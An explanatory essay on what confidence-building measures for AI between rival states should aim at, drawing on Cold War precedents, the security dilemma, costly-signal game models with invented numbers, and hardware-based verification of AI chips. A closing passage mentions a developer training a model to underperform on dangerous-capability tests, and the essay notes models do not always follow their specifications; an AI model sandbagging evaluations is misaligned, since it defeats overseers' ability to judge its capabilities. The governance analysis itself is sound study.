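# What confidence-building measures for AI should build confidence about, and how rival states can find common interests

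## What are confidence-building measures, and why is their aim for AI unsettled?

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that states take, usually voluntarily, to reduce the risk of a war that nobody wants. For example, two rival governments might tell each other about military exercises before they start, keep an emergency line open between their defence ministries, or invite each other's officers to watch their manoeuvres. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) defines CBMs as planned steps meant to keep fighting from starting or escalating, ease military tension and help countries trust each other. Rivals can adopt them without settling their dispute. According to UNODA, the two sides do not need equal forces or a shared view of the security situation, but both must want to avoid escalation.

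Researchers, diplomats and AI companies now propose many confidence-building measures for artificial intelligence, but they seldom explain what a state should become more confident about.

CBMs differ from arms control. *AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes arms control as agreements to forgo researching, building, fielding or using certain weapons. A CBM usually leaves a state's arsenal unchanged and changes what the other side knows about it, or how forces behave when they meet. An arms control treaty is also legally binding, whereas with CBMs, according to UNODA, a government "only commits to those it wants to commit to". The UN's guidelines on CBMs, quoted in a report hosted on the legal database vLex, describe them as "neither a substitute nor a pre-condition for disarmament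 measures".

Verification, which means checking by technical or physical means that a state is doing what it says, can serve a treaty or CBM. UNODA's *Military Confidence-Building Measures* lists observation and verification as one of five categories of measure, with items such as surveillance flights over each other's territory. Many CBMs have no verification. Ioana Puscas, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pointed out in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that CBMs are voluntary, which has limited how far anyone can verify them, and that states may apply them selectively or use them to deceive. Because a hotline either works or does not, these problems matter much less for it than for a declaration about software.

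The modern history of confidence-building measures starts soon after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), agreeing to set up a direct link between their governments "for use in time of emergency". President Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation". In 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Washington proposed talks on dangerous encounters between the two navies, and in 1972 the two sides signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which regulated risky manoeuvres and harassment. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Puscas with the same title as the earlier paper, traces the phrase "confidence-building measures" in diplomatic language to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975. In the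 Act, 35 states agreed to voluntarily exchange information about major military activities, give notice of them and let others observe them. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verification, including on-site inspections, and the Vienna Document of 1990 kept the inspections and added a yearly exchange of military information.

These agreements already served different purposes. A leader can use a hotline to ask what the other side intends by a move, while a general staff can use a yearly exchange of information to learn what military capabilities the other side has.

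Puscas sorts CBMs into actions to take, which cover transparency and cooperation, and actions to avoid, which are constraints. Transparency measures share information. For example, a government could publish the steps its lawyers follow to review whether an AI-enabled weapon is lawful. In cooperation measures, states work together, for instance by sending technical experts to agree on common terms and standards for AI safety. Constraints are commitments not to do something, such as use AI in nuclear operations, and are the closest of the three to arms control. In multilateral talks, states have accepted constraints less often than the other two kinds, but they have accepted them more readily between two countries or within one region. The categories overlap. For example, a government that publishes its method of legal review and then trains foreign lawyers to use it has moved from transparency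 to cooperation.

### How the idea reached AI

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, made an early case for applying CBMs to military AI. They argued that militaries interpret each other's actions through unwritten rules of warfare, and that a new technology may change those rules in ways no state can be certain of until it has been used in combat. Talks that borrow from Cold War methods might let states learn some of this without fighting first. They also warned that such measures would probably fail today unless states adapted them to current conditions.

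The following year, Horowitz and Scharre turned the idea into a catalogue of measures, ranging from talks between academics to rules for how autonomous vehicles should behave in contested areas. They based it on the interest they say all countries have in preventing inadvertent war, which is a conflict that starts or grows without any government intending it.

A workshop run by the AI company OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, extended the idea beyond the armed forces. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results, which concern foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. The participants proposed measures including crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, watermarks on AI-generated content, and joint exercises to probe models for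 weaknesses. They were concerned about human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation through misperception. A measure that helps with one of these harms may do nothing for another. In March 2022, for example, a forged video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender. A reliable mark showing where a video came from could help expose such a forgery, but it would not stop a model from explaining how to build a weapon.

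UNIDIR had meanwhile begun its own project, which ran from 2022 to 2024. The first phase mapped the risks of AI to international security, and the second looked for measures to address them. The project initially covered only military AI, but by its end it covered AI in international peace and security more broadly. The 2024 report sets out ten groups of possible measures, which UNIDIR also tried out on diplomats. Before listing them, Puscas raises questions that states would have to discuss, including "What should be the aim of CBMs for AI? Build confidence about what exactly?" Puscas then asks how states can identify common interests, and which areas and risks deserve priority. Other questions concern process, such as who should take part and at what cost, and content, such as which type of measure could address which risk.

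The report leaves the questions about objectives for states to answer. Those answers matter because nobody can judge a measure without knowing what it is for. A published guide to good practice in testing software might be quite useful to a government that worries its rival will field unreliable systems in a hurry, but the government would learn almost nothing from it about whether the rival plans an attack.

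The UN Secretary-General's report *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) lists several practical challenges for confidence-building measures on military AI. The board, a group of expert advisers, had still not decided whether the measures should target safety risks, security risks or both, which actors they should apply to, or which outcomes they should prevent. Its full recommendations are due in June 2027.

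### Why AI is harder to be confident about than tanks

Some of the older measures had a much clearer aim. The 1999 version of the Vienna Document limited how many exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks a state could hold within three calendar years, and how many with more than 13,000 troops or 300 tanks it could hold within one. The early CBMs dealt largely with the fear of surprise attack. A large ground attack requires massed troops and armour, and an exercise is good cover for massing them. Tanks are also convenient to count because they belong to an army, inspectors can see them, and their capabilities change little from year to year.

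AI has no such unit. Horowitz and Scharre compare it to computers or the internal combustion engine rather than to discrete technologies such as missiles and aircraft. Armed forces can use it to pick recruits, watch for incoming missiles or steer a drone, and the consequences of failure depend on the use. In 2022, Puscas gave the examples of a faulty system that sends equipment to the wrong troops and one that lets a drone stray into a neighbour's airspace at a tense moment. Confidence about a rival's AI is therefore a vague aim, because it could refer to any of these uses. Talks that deal only with weapons also miss part of the problem. Shoker and colleagues observe that the UN negotiations on conventional weapons leave out generative models, which are not obviously weapons but can still influence a conflict.

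Much of what matters is also software, which overhead images can't show. Two drones with the same airframe may differ greatly in how autonomous they are. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states mark their systems to signal the degree of autonomy, which would have little point if observers could already tell from the outside. They expect that the shift of military power into software could make it harder for governments to judge relative strength, though they add that AI that sifts intelligence might make military power more transparent. Such AI probably helps more with finding ships and troops than with learning what a rival's code will do.

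Civilian and military AI are hard to separate. The same model can serve a hospital and a military headquarters, so a declaration that covers only the defence ministry's systems may omit the country's most capable ones. The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar problem. Puscas notes that a government may declare no major changes under it even though its biotechnology industry has advanced significantly. Most developers of foundation models are also private companies. A ministry can report its own tanks, but it may not know what a company's newest model can do, and the company may not want to tell it. Shoker and colleagues propose that some measures could start with the companies, and the United Nations report calls for better ways to build trust between states and private actors.

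Even a candid developer could give an inaccurate answer. Shoker and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities are not obvious once training ends, and that new ones are often discovered only in later testing. An honest declaration can therefore turn out to be wrong a few months later, even if nobody has built anything new.

CBMs for AI are still possible. States developed CBMs for outer space even though, as participants in UNIDIR's consultation remarked, they never agreed on what a space weapon is. But rocket launches, orbits and re-entries are definite events at definite times, so a state can give notice of them whatever it thinks a space weapon is. A CBM for AI needs to cover something equally definite.

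The proposals contain four candidates for what CBMs for AI could build confidence about, and a single incident can raise all four. Suppose an autonomous drone crosses a disputed border during a crisis. The neighbouring government will want to know its rival's intentions, including whether the rival sent the drone on purpose and what it plans to do next. UNODA lists mistaken perceptions of motives first among the things that CBMs should correct in the short term. The government will also want to know the capabilities of this drone and others like it.

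The crossing may instead have been unintended, the result of a failure in the navigation software. The doubt is then about reliability, or whether the rival's systems do what their designers intended. Knowing how capable a system is does not settle this because, as Shoker and colleagues stress, a model's performance can improve with little change in its safety. The last candidate is human control, meaning whether a person decided on the crossing and whether anyone could have called the drone back. Reliability does not guarantee control. A drone can fly exactly as designed and still be impossible to recall once the radio link drops, a risk CNAS warns of for autonomous systems in general.

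## What does it mean to be confident about a rival state?

In everyday speech, having confidence in someone means thinking well of them, but a state can also be confident that a rival is dangerous. If a government asks whether its rival sent a drone across the border on purpose and learns that it did, the government will be more confident about the rival's intentions and also more worried. Proposals for confidence-building measures often fail to distinguish these two senses of confidence from each other, or from trust, reassurance and predictability.

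An early definition has the same ambiguity. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) quotes the Norwegian scholar Johan Jørgen Holst, who wrote in 1983 that CBMs should strengthen "belief in the trustworthiness of the announced intentions of other states" and in the facts of their military activities and capacities. The part about facts is neutral, since an inspector who counts tanks may find more than anyone hoped. The part about intentions favours trust, because it covers only what a government has announced and only the belief that the government means it. A measure that exposed an announcement as false would not fit the definition, even though it would tell neighbouring states something they badly needed to know.

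### Trust, reassurance and predictability

Scholars define trust in several ways. According to *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020), the political scientist Andrew Kydd defines it as one state's estimate of the probability that another is benign, meaning that the other state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Trust in this sense is a belief about a rival's preferences, and a state can hold it without knowing anything about the rival's weapons.

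Other definitions separate trust from evidence. The E-International Relations essay *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* adopts Lars Svendsen's view that trusting means acting as if a predictable future will come about without having fully worked out the prediction. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) makes a similar idea measurable. In its simulations, an agent trusts its partner when it has seen enough cooperation to stop checking every move. By this standard, two neighbours who inspect each other's bases every month may be very confident about each other without any trust. The simulations also found that when checking takes substantial resources, agents that check less can sustain more cooperation, even where cheating is tempting. This benefit is probably small for rival states, because a government that stops watching a rival's missiles takes a much larger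 risk than an agent in a simulation.

Reassurance is an action rather than a belief. One state does or says something to make another think better of it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated that he would withdraw the missiles, he also told President Kennedy that the Soviet government understood perfectly well that it could not successfully attack the United States. Washington therefore had no reason to strike first. Reassurance can be honest or dishonest, so it may make the rival's belief more accurate or less accurate.

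Predictability means that others can tell what a state will do, whatever they think of its motives. If a coastguard turns back every foreign ship that enters a disputed strait, its neighbours can predict its behaviour very well without trusting it. Much Western thinking about CBMs in the 1980s aimed at something close to predictability. In *Building Confidence and Security in Europe*, a RAND Corporation study, Ben-Horin, Darilek and colleagues (1986) reduced the stated American and NATO objectives to three: discouraging threats of force as political intimidation, reducing misunderstanding and miscalculation, and making surprise attack less likely. None requires either side to think well of the other. Miotto adds that established measures make departures from routine easier to notice. If a state has given notice of its exercises for years and then moves troops without notice, its neighbours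 know that something has changed.

Good intentions do not make a state predictable either. Its government may fall, or its equipment may fail.

### Assured reliance

In *Trust by Design?*, a brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, Marijan (2025) tries to put trust in military AI on a firmer basis through "assured reliance", which rests on clear claims, evidence and people who answer for the outcome. The idea applies to AI systems, the organisations that use them and relations between states. A commander might rely on a targeting tool because tests have shown how it behaves. An army can support that reliance with procedures such as training operators and reviewing records after an incident. Between states, trust is the expectation that others will use AI responsibly and predictably and keep their commitments.

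An army may have good grounds for relying on its own software even if its neighbours have no grounds for relying on the army. Marijan proposes linking these two kinds of confidence through a "human agency impact assessment" for any AI that influences the use of force. It would record which tasks the AI performs, how heavy the operator's workload is, how the system might fail and who has the authority to stop it. Marijan expects rivals to be less anxious about each other's AI if they know that humans are firmly in control, but for the assessment to reassure them, they would have to see it and believe it.

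Marijan also wants trust to be calibrated, because people can rely on AI too much or too little. Marijan cites reports that some Israeli operators in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each target an AI system suggested. If the reports are accurate, these operators trusted the system a great deal, but it is unclear how typical this was because Israel has not disclosed its procedures.

Confidence in a machine is easier to calibrate than confidence in a government. Engineers can run a tool thousands of times and compare its outputs with the right answers, but nobody can test a rival government this way, and the rival may want to mislead. Marijan accepts that trust by design cannot solve strategic deception. The brief recommends an international registry in which states would report each year on their military AI, including accidents and near misses, perhaps with a neutral body assessing the reports.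 Such a body could notice gaps and contradictions, but it would struggle to find a programme that a government had left out.

### The security dilemma

Two states that both want peace may still arm against each other, even if neither is deceiving the other. Jervis explains this through the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that if the German fleet became superior, the German army could conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Royal Navy, which Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open, could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whether or not Britain intended to.

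Each side may prefer that both hold back and still arm because it fears being the only one to hold back. It may even overlook the possibility that both could hold back. A British army memorandum from 1903 discussed a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and favoured building. Jervis points out that the writer never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

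The dilemma is worse when leaders do not see that their own arms frighten others. In 1949 the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression. He added that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet protest against the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. A government that thinks this way cannot discover that its rival is merely afraid, because it treats every sign of fear as a sign of guilt.

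Some states can be more relaxed about their rivals than others. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island and could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear, but Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long. Jervis also argues that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. Much military software gives no outward sign of whether it is for attack or defence, so a government has to judge its rival's intentions from something else.

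### A worked example

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race ahead with some military use of AI or hold back. The table uses invented numbers to show how much each outcome is worth to one of them.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

This state does best when both restrain, so it has no wish to exploit its rival, but it gets nothing if it restrains alone. Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, while racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if *p* is at least 2/3. If the state thinks the chance is 1/2, restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5, so it will race even though it would much prefer that both restrain.

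The threshold depends on how vulnerable the state is, which is the difference between Britain and Austria. If the state were harder to hurt, so that restraining alone was worth 1 rather than 0, it would need only a 1/2 chance that its rival would also show restraint.

The state does not know what kind of rival it faces. A cooperative rival has the same preferences as the state, whereas an exploitative one would most like to race while the other side shows restraint. In this simplified example, cooperative rivals always show restraint and exploitative ones always race, so the chance of restraint is the chance that the rival is cooperative. The state initially puts this chance at 1/2.

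Now suppose the rival adopts a measure that takes little effort, such as publishing a statement of principles. A cooperative state would do this with probability 0.9 and an exploitative one with probability 0.6. If 50 of 100 possible rivals are cooperative and 50 are exploitative, 45 of the cooperative ones and 30 of the exploitative ones would adopt the measure. A rival that adopts it therefore has a 45 in 75, or 0.60, chance of being cooperative, and the state still races.

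A measure that requires sacrifice works better. Suppose that cooperative states adopt it with probability 0.9, as before, but exploitative ones with probability only 0.2. Then 45 cooperative and 10 exploitative rivals would adopt it, and the state's belief that a rival adopting it is cooperative rises to 45 out of 55, or 0.82. Restraint is worth about 3.3 and racing about 2.8, so the state holds back.

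A rival's refusal of the easy measure is more informative than its adoption. Only 5 of the 50 cooperative rivals would refuse it, compared with 20 of the exploitative ones, so a refusal lowers the belief that a rival is cooperative from 0.50 to 0.20.

Two easy measures would raise the belief to 0.69 if exploitative states decided on each one independently. These states probably would not, because a state that adopts the first measure for show has the same reason to adopt the second. Adding easy measures may therefore not bring a state to the threshold.

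### Costly signals

A costly signal is an action that a state with bad intentions would find much harder to take than a state with good ones. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) developed a theory of how states can use such signals to reassure each other, and found that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing to send the signal than untrustworthy ones. For example, a state that gives up forces suited to attack loses its chance of conquest, which matters much more to an expansionist state than to one that only wants to be safe.

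Outsiders can also set the conditions a state must meet to show its commitment to cooperation. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applied this idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Candidates had to meet certain standards before they could join, and states more committed to cooperation were more willing to meet them.

Restraint is risky for cooperative states too. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, object that a frightened state will not dare to send a signal risky enough to be believable, while a hostile state can copy any signal that is safe enough to send. Kydd answers that, however low trust is at the start, there should be some first step small enough for a cooperative state to risk but important enough that an exploitative state would rather seize the immediate gain than take it. If both sides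 take that step, they can move on to larger ones.

Yoder and Haynes tested this answer on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played a two-round game for small sums of money. Some players had cooperative incentives and others exploitative ones. Each knew their own type and the probability (1/3, 1/2 or 2/3) that their partner was cooperative. The stakes in the first round ranged from a fifth of those in the second to twice as much as those in the second. At the lowest first-round stakes, less than 60 per cent of cooperative first moves came from cooperative players, so such a move revealed little about a player's type. At the highest stakes, nearly 85 per cent did, but fewer players made a cooperative first move. Pairs of cooperative players were most likely to end up working together when the stakes were in between, as Kydd had predicted.

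Players' initial trust mattered much more than Kydd's theory predicts. When the chance of a cooperative partner was 1/3, pairs of cooperative players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students playing for a dollar, so heads of government may behave differently. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and real rivals rarely know how likely their partner is to be cooperative or what their partner's possible payoffs are. Costly signals seem to work, but they work least well when states start with little trust and most need them.

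### What the example leaves out

The worked example leaves out each side's doubts about whether the other trusts it. Like the state, a cooperative rival will hold back only if it expects restraint in return. If the state is 0.82 sure that its rival is cooperative, it must also be at least 0.81 sure that a cooperative rival trusts it enough to hold back. Otherwise, the overall chance of restraint falls below 2/3. The rival has to make the same calculation about the state, and so on without end. A measure that both sides adopt, and that each sees the other adopt, can help. Secret intelligence cannot, because a spy who convinces one government that its rival is peaceful leaves the rival as worried as before.

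The probabilities are also much less certain than they look. Nobody can observe how often exploitative states adopt a given measure, so each government has to guess, and two governments can draw quite different conclusions from the same measure. A suspicious government will guess high. If it thinks an exploitative state would adopt even the costly measure with probability 0.8, its belief rises only from 0.50 to 0.53.

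The example also treats intentions as fixed and racing as a choice. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a state that is content today may not be content in ten years. A state might also do harm without choosing to, through a faulty system or an officer who ignores orders. A better estimate of whether the rival is cooperative would not show how likely such harm is.

### Should beliefs become more favourable or more accurate?

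There is a serious case for aiming at favourable beliefs. In the worked example, two cooperative states that each put the chance of the other's restraint at 1/2 will both race and get 2. With enough optimism, both would restrain and get 4. Such beliefs can also be self-fulfilling, since each side restrains if it expects the other to. Jervis describes the reverse, in which a state that voices its suspicions makes others expect the worst of it and so more likely to act on their fears. Jervis even suggests that a state should stress or exaggerate how much it gains from mutual cooperation, so that its rival will believe it means to cooperate.

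The case depends on the rival really being cooperative. In the 1930s many British leaders thought that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis traces this partly to their view of how the First World War had begun, which made them wary of provoking a frightened state. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the existing order, but because Hitler was not, it helped to destroy Europe. If CBMs aim to create favourable beliefs about a rival, states with something to hide gain the most from them.

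A government can lose by either overestimating or underestimating the chance that its rival will show restraint. Suppose the true chance is 0.5 and the government believes it is 0.8. It will show restraint and get 2 on average, when racing would have brought 2.5. If the true chance is 0.9 and the government believes it is 0.5, it will race and get 2.9 on average, when restraint would have brought 3.6. With these numbers, underestimating the chance leads to the larger loss, which supports the advocates of reassurance, but accurate information would also correct that mistake.

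Sharing accurate information can invite attack. Miotto doubts that states will publicly admit the limitations and biases of their military AI, because this could reveal gaps in its effectiveness. Such caution is reasonable, since a hostile neighbour that learned exactly when a missile-warning system fails would know when to strike. Revealing intentions can also put a state at a disadvantage, because a rival that thinks the state has no choice but to cooperate can demand more from it.

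Accuracy is still the better aim, provided that states choose carefully what information to share. Notice of an exercise corrects a dangerous misreading and gives away little that an enemy could use, whereas a list of software faults might help an enemy considerably without correcting any misreading. Accurate information about a cooperative rival is also favourable, so a state that aims for accuracy gives up little reassurance. Similarly, Jervis values inspection because it relieves immediate worries and warns of coming dangers, although even a perfect system could not guarantee that a peaceful state will remain peaceful. Jervis also recommends dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking much.

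## Can the measures build confidence in a rival's intentions and capabilities?

Governments have used confidence-building measures for decades to learn about each other's intentions and military capabilities. AI makes both harder to judge. A country's goals may change if it gains a large lead in AI, and a software update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks.

### What published strategies and declarations can show

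States usually make their intentions known by publishing them. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Transparency and Confidence-Building Measures* (2013), experts from 15 countries recommended that states publish their policies and strategies for outer space, including those on security. Miotto proposes something similar for military AI, based on the Vienna Document's chapter on defence planning. Under that chapter, states tell each other how they intend to organise, train and equip their forces in the medium to long term, and what they expect to spend. A state could add its spending on AI research, the AI-enabled equipment it plans to buy and any new doctrine for using it. Other states could then ask for clarification or discuss the doctrine with that state's senior officers at a seminar.

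A published doctrine can be informative because armies train and buy equipment to fit it, so a government that publishes one doctrine and follows another will probably leave evidence. If a doctrine says that a human operator must approve every drone strike, but the army then orders thousands of attack drones with no radio link, its neighbours have good reason to doubt the doctrine.

A doctrine is much less useful for predicting what a government will do in a crisis. It contains only what the government was willing to publish, and a new government can replace it. The United Nations experts thought that other parties should be able to confirm that a state is carrying out a measure. Anyone can confirm that a state has published a doctrine, but the promises in it are harder to confirm. Since 2004, several states have adopted a policy of not being the first to place weapons in space. Others might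 detect a breach, but nothing they observe beforehand can prove that the promise will hold. If a state broke a promise never to let AI start an attack, even the breach could go undetected, because the victim might be unable to tell whether a person or a program had chosen the target.

### Showing restraint with a large lead in AI

Promises become harder to believe if one state pulls far ahead. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use a large lead in AI to overpower other countries. Such a lead might help it design new weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. At the extreme, it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that it could dominate other countries in every form of power indefinitely. They stress that this may never be possible, partly because the United States would have to be nearly safe from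 retaliation. But a rival that fears such an advantage might start a war while it still can, and the United States would benefit from preventing that war.

It also would not reassure China much that private companies build the most advanced American models. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind, which made the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles to reassurance. The first, the power shift problem, is that a penalty that restrains a state today may do little to restrain it once it is far stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the state's aims may change, because new people take office or dominance becomes tempting once it is within reach.

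They set out the power shift problem in a simple model. The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival does not know which. The rival decides whether to start a preventive war. If it doesn't start one, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. Dominance is worth *V* to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Suppose the leader has publicly promised restraint and would lose *m* by breaking the promise. An aggressive leader then gets *V* − *m* from breaking the promise and 0 from keeping it, so it will keep the promise only if *m* is at least *V*.

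A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. If dominance is worth 100 and breaking a promise loses a leader 30 in reputation, an aggressive leader gains 70 by breaking its promise. If it instead spends the 30 in advance as a sign of good faith, that money is gone whatever it does later. It ends with 70 if it uses its advantage and −30 if it does not, so it still has reason to use the advantage. The payment also doesn't reveal whether the leader is aggressive. Costly signals normally work because states with bad intentions are reluctant to send them, but here an aggressive leader would be eager to pay because doing so gives it more time.

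If *m* were larger than *V*, both kinds of leader would make and keep the promise. The rival would still not know whether the leader was aggressive, but it would have much less need to know. Patell and Guest doubt that the loss of reputation alone could ever be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become so strong.

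They also judge that the United States could start on the first five measures in the table soon, while the last three depend partly on technology that does not exist.

| Measure | What the United States would do | How credible Patell and Guest judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | Give assurances and keep up regular talks | Some evidence of current aims, but too cheap to be enough alone |
| Model specifications | Write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave | A useful signal but no guarantee, since models do not always follow their specifications |
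| Appointments | Give senior posts to people with a record of restraint | Weak alone, stronger alongside public statements |
| Secret weapons programmes | Give Congress fuller reports on weapons derived from AI | A signal of restraint that could also suggest such weapons are coming |
| War powers | Require the president to consult Congress before a first strike | Makes a broken promise more costly at home, but a law limited to long operations would miss a quick strike |
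| Escrow | Place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them after a breach | Among the more promising signals, if the stake is large enough |
| Active shields | Build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack | Could rule out a first strike, but rivals would have to verify the weapons and most of the arsenal would have to be of this kind |
| Automatic degradation | Set key assets to lock or self-destruct after a first strike | A real penalty, but false alarms could be disastrous |

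Escrow is the least familiar of these measures. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Because the chips would remain useful abroad, they could stay there indefinitely, and no one would have to decide when to return them. The United States might try to retake them by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

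Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance would be very difficult if a rival were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it, but they are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. In their model, the rival goes to war only if its expected loss from being overpowered is greater than its loss from war. Suppose it would lose 100 if overpowered and 40 in a war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of being overpowered is above 40%. A rival that is sure the United States will gain the advantage, and thinks there is a 50% chance the United States would abuse it, will attack. If the rival also thinks there is only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it first, the overall chance of being overpowered falls to 12.5% and the rival has no reason to attack. Modest measures could therefore influence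 a rival whose estimate lies between these two cases.

The argument is theoretical. Patell and Guest leave open whether restraint is better than keeping AI capabilities balanced between states, and how other countries could make similar commitments. They also worry that if the United States proves it can bind itself, it could face pressure to make unreasonable promises.

Some of the measures would also require a lot of information about capabilities. For example, a guarantee that American AI could not be used to help overpower a rival would reassure that rival only if it could check the systems it knew about and confirm that there were no others.

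### Why counting weapons misses the software

The United Nations experts on space divided confidence-building measures into those dealing with capabilities and those dealing with behaviours. A visit to a rocket launch site mostly gives information about capabilities, while advance notice of a launch, or of a manoeuvre that might endanger another country's satellite, deals with behaviour.

The difference matters more for AI because capabilities are much harder to observe. Under a measure about capabilities, the state flying the drone across a disputed border might tell its neighbour whether the drone's software can choose its own targets, but the neighbour could not easily check this. A measure about behaviour might require notice of any drone flight within ten kilometres of the border, which a radar operator could check.

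The Vienna Document is designed for equipment that inspectors can count. Miotto considers how it might apply to AI in the weapons it covers, such as battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles and combat aircraft, and finds that it does not deal with military uses of AI. An army could install new navigation and target-recognition software in 300 old tanks, and its next annual report would still show 300 tanks of the same model. The army could also install the software after an inspection or remove it before one. Even thoroughly revised rules for this equipment would leave gaps, because the document does not cover warships or the systems that control nuclear weapons.

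Miotto suggests concentrating on the hardware and what states do with it, rather than inspecting the software. Engineers disagree about how far anyone can test whether a military AI system will behave as intended, and states would probably refuse to let rivals test theirs. If a country starts flying AI-guided reconnaissance drones along a border, its neighbours may care more about why it sent them than about how well they navigate.

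Besides the exchanges on doctrine and spending, Miotto proposes contact points for incidents involving military AI, a shared record of them, and demonstrations of new equipment. The Vienna Document already requires a state that deploys a new type of major weapon to show it to the other participants. A state could demonstrate how an armoured vehicle plans its own route without handing over the algorithm or training data. This limited openness has some precedent. Between 2013 and 2016 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose members negotiated the Vienna Document, adopted 16 voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of information on doctrine. But states that distrust each other have been less willing to let rivals observe their cyber exercises.

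These proposals are realistic, but a rival would learn only a little about capabilities from them. The host of a demonstration chooses the route, the weather and the version of the software. The host may show the vehicle at its best to impress an adversary, or hide the vehicle's most advanced functions. The requirement to demonstrate new types of weapon would also reveal little about old tanks with new software unless states agreed that a major update makes a weapon new. Miotto's measures are better at showing how a state intends to use AI and at exposing sudden changes in its behaviour.

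### The disclosure problem

States could agree to disclose more, but disclosure exposes weaknesses, and the information that reassures a rival may also help it catch up. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that the openness needed to check each other's AI development could speed up the transfer of technology between competing states. If a laboratory proves that its model is harmless by showing exactly how it trained the model, it also shows its rival how to train one. Counting tanks carries less of this risk, because it does not teach an inspector how to build them.

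Secrecy can also deter attack. A government that does not know how well its neighbour's air defences work may decide not to test them, and an honest report that they work badly would remove this protection. But countries with good defences have a reason to advertise them, so rivals may start to read silence as weakness. Or rivals may assume that the hidden capabilities are strong and build more weapons of their own. Secrecy is therefore probably more useful to a weak state that fears attack than to a strong state that others fear.

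### Checking a claim without seeing the system

A rival may be able to check a claim about an AI system without seeing the system itself. Petrie and colleagues propose building the means to do this into AI chips, using a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which would handle all data and instructions going to and from the chip. This processor would record the chip's work and sign the record with a secret digital key. Processors across a data centre could then combine their records into a single statement, for example that a certain model took fewer than a given number of calculations to train. The rival would learn that the statement was true without learning the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the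 key, and its processor could no longer sign records.

The same hardware could confirm roughly where a chip is, or that a model scored below some limit on a test of dangerous abilities. States could also program it to enforce rules, for example by blocking very large training runs that other governments had not approved.

A rival can't learn everything it wants to know from a chip. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model searching for flaws in a computer system. The calculations are the same whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the hardware can't reveal the owner's intentions. A developer could also cheat on tests of a model's abilities by training it to do badly on them. Military equipment is even harder to verify. A guarantee processor in a drone might confirm which limits the software contains, but the drone's owner could swap the chip when a war began.

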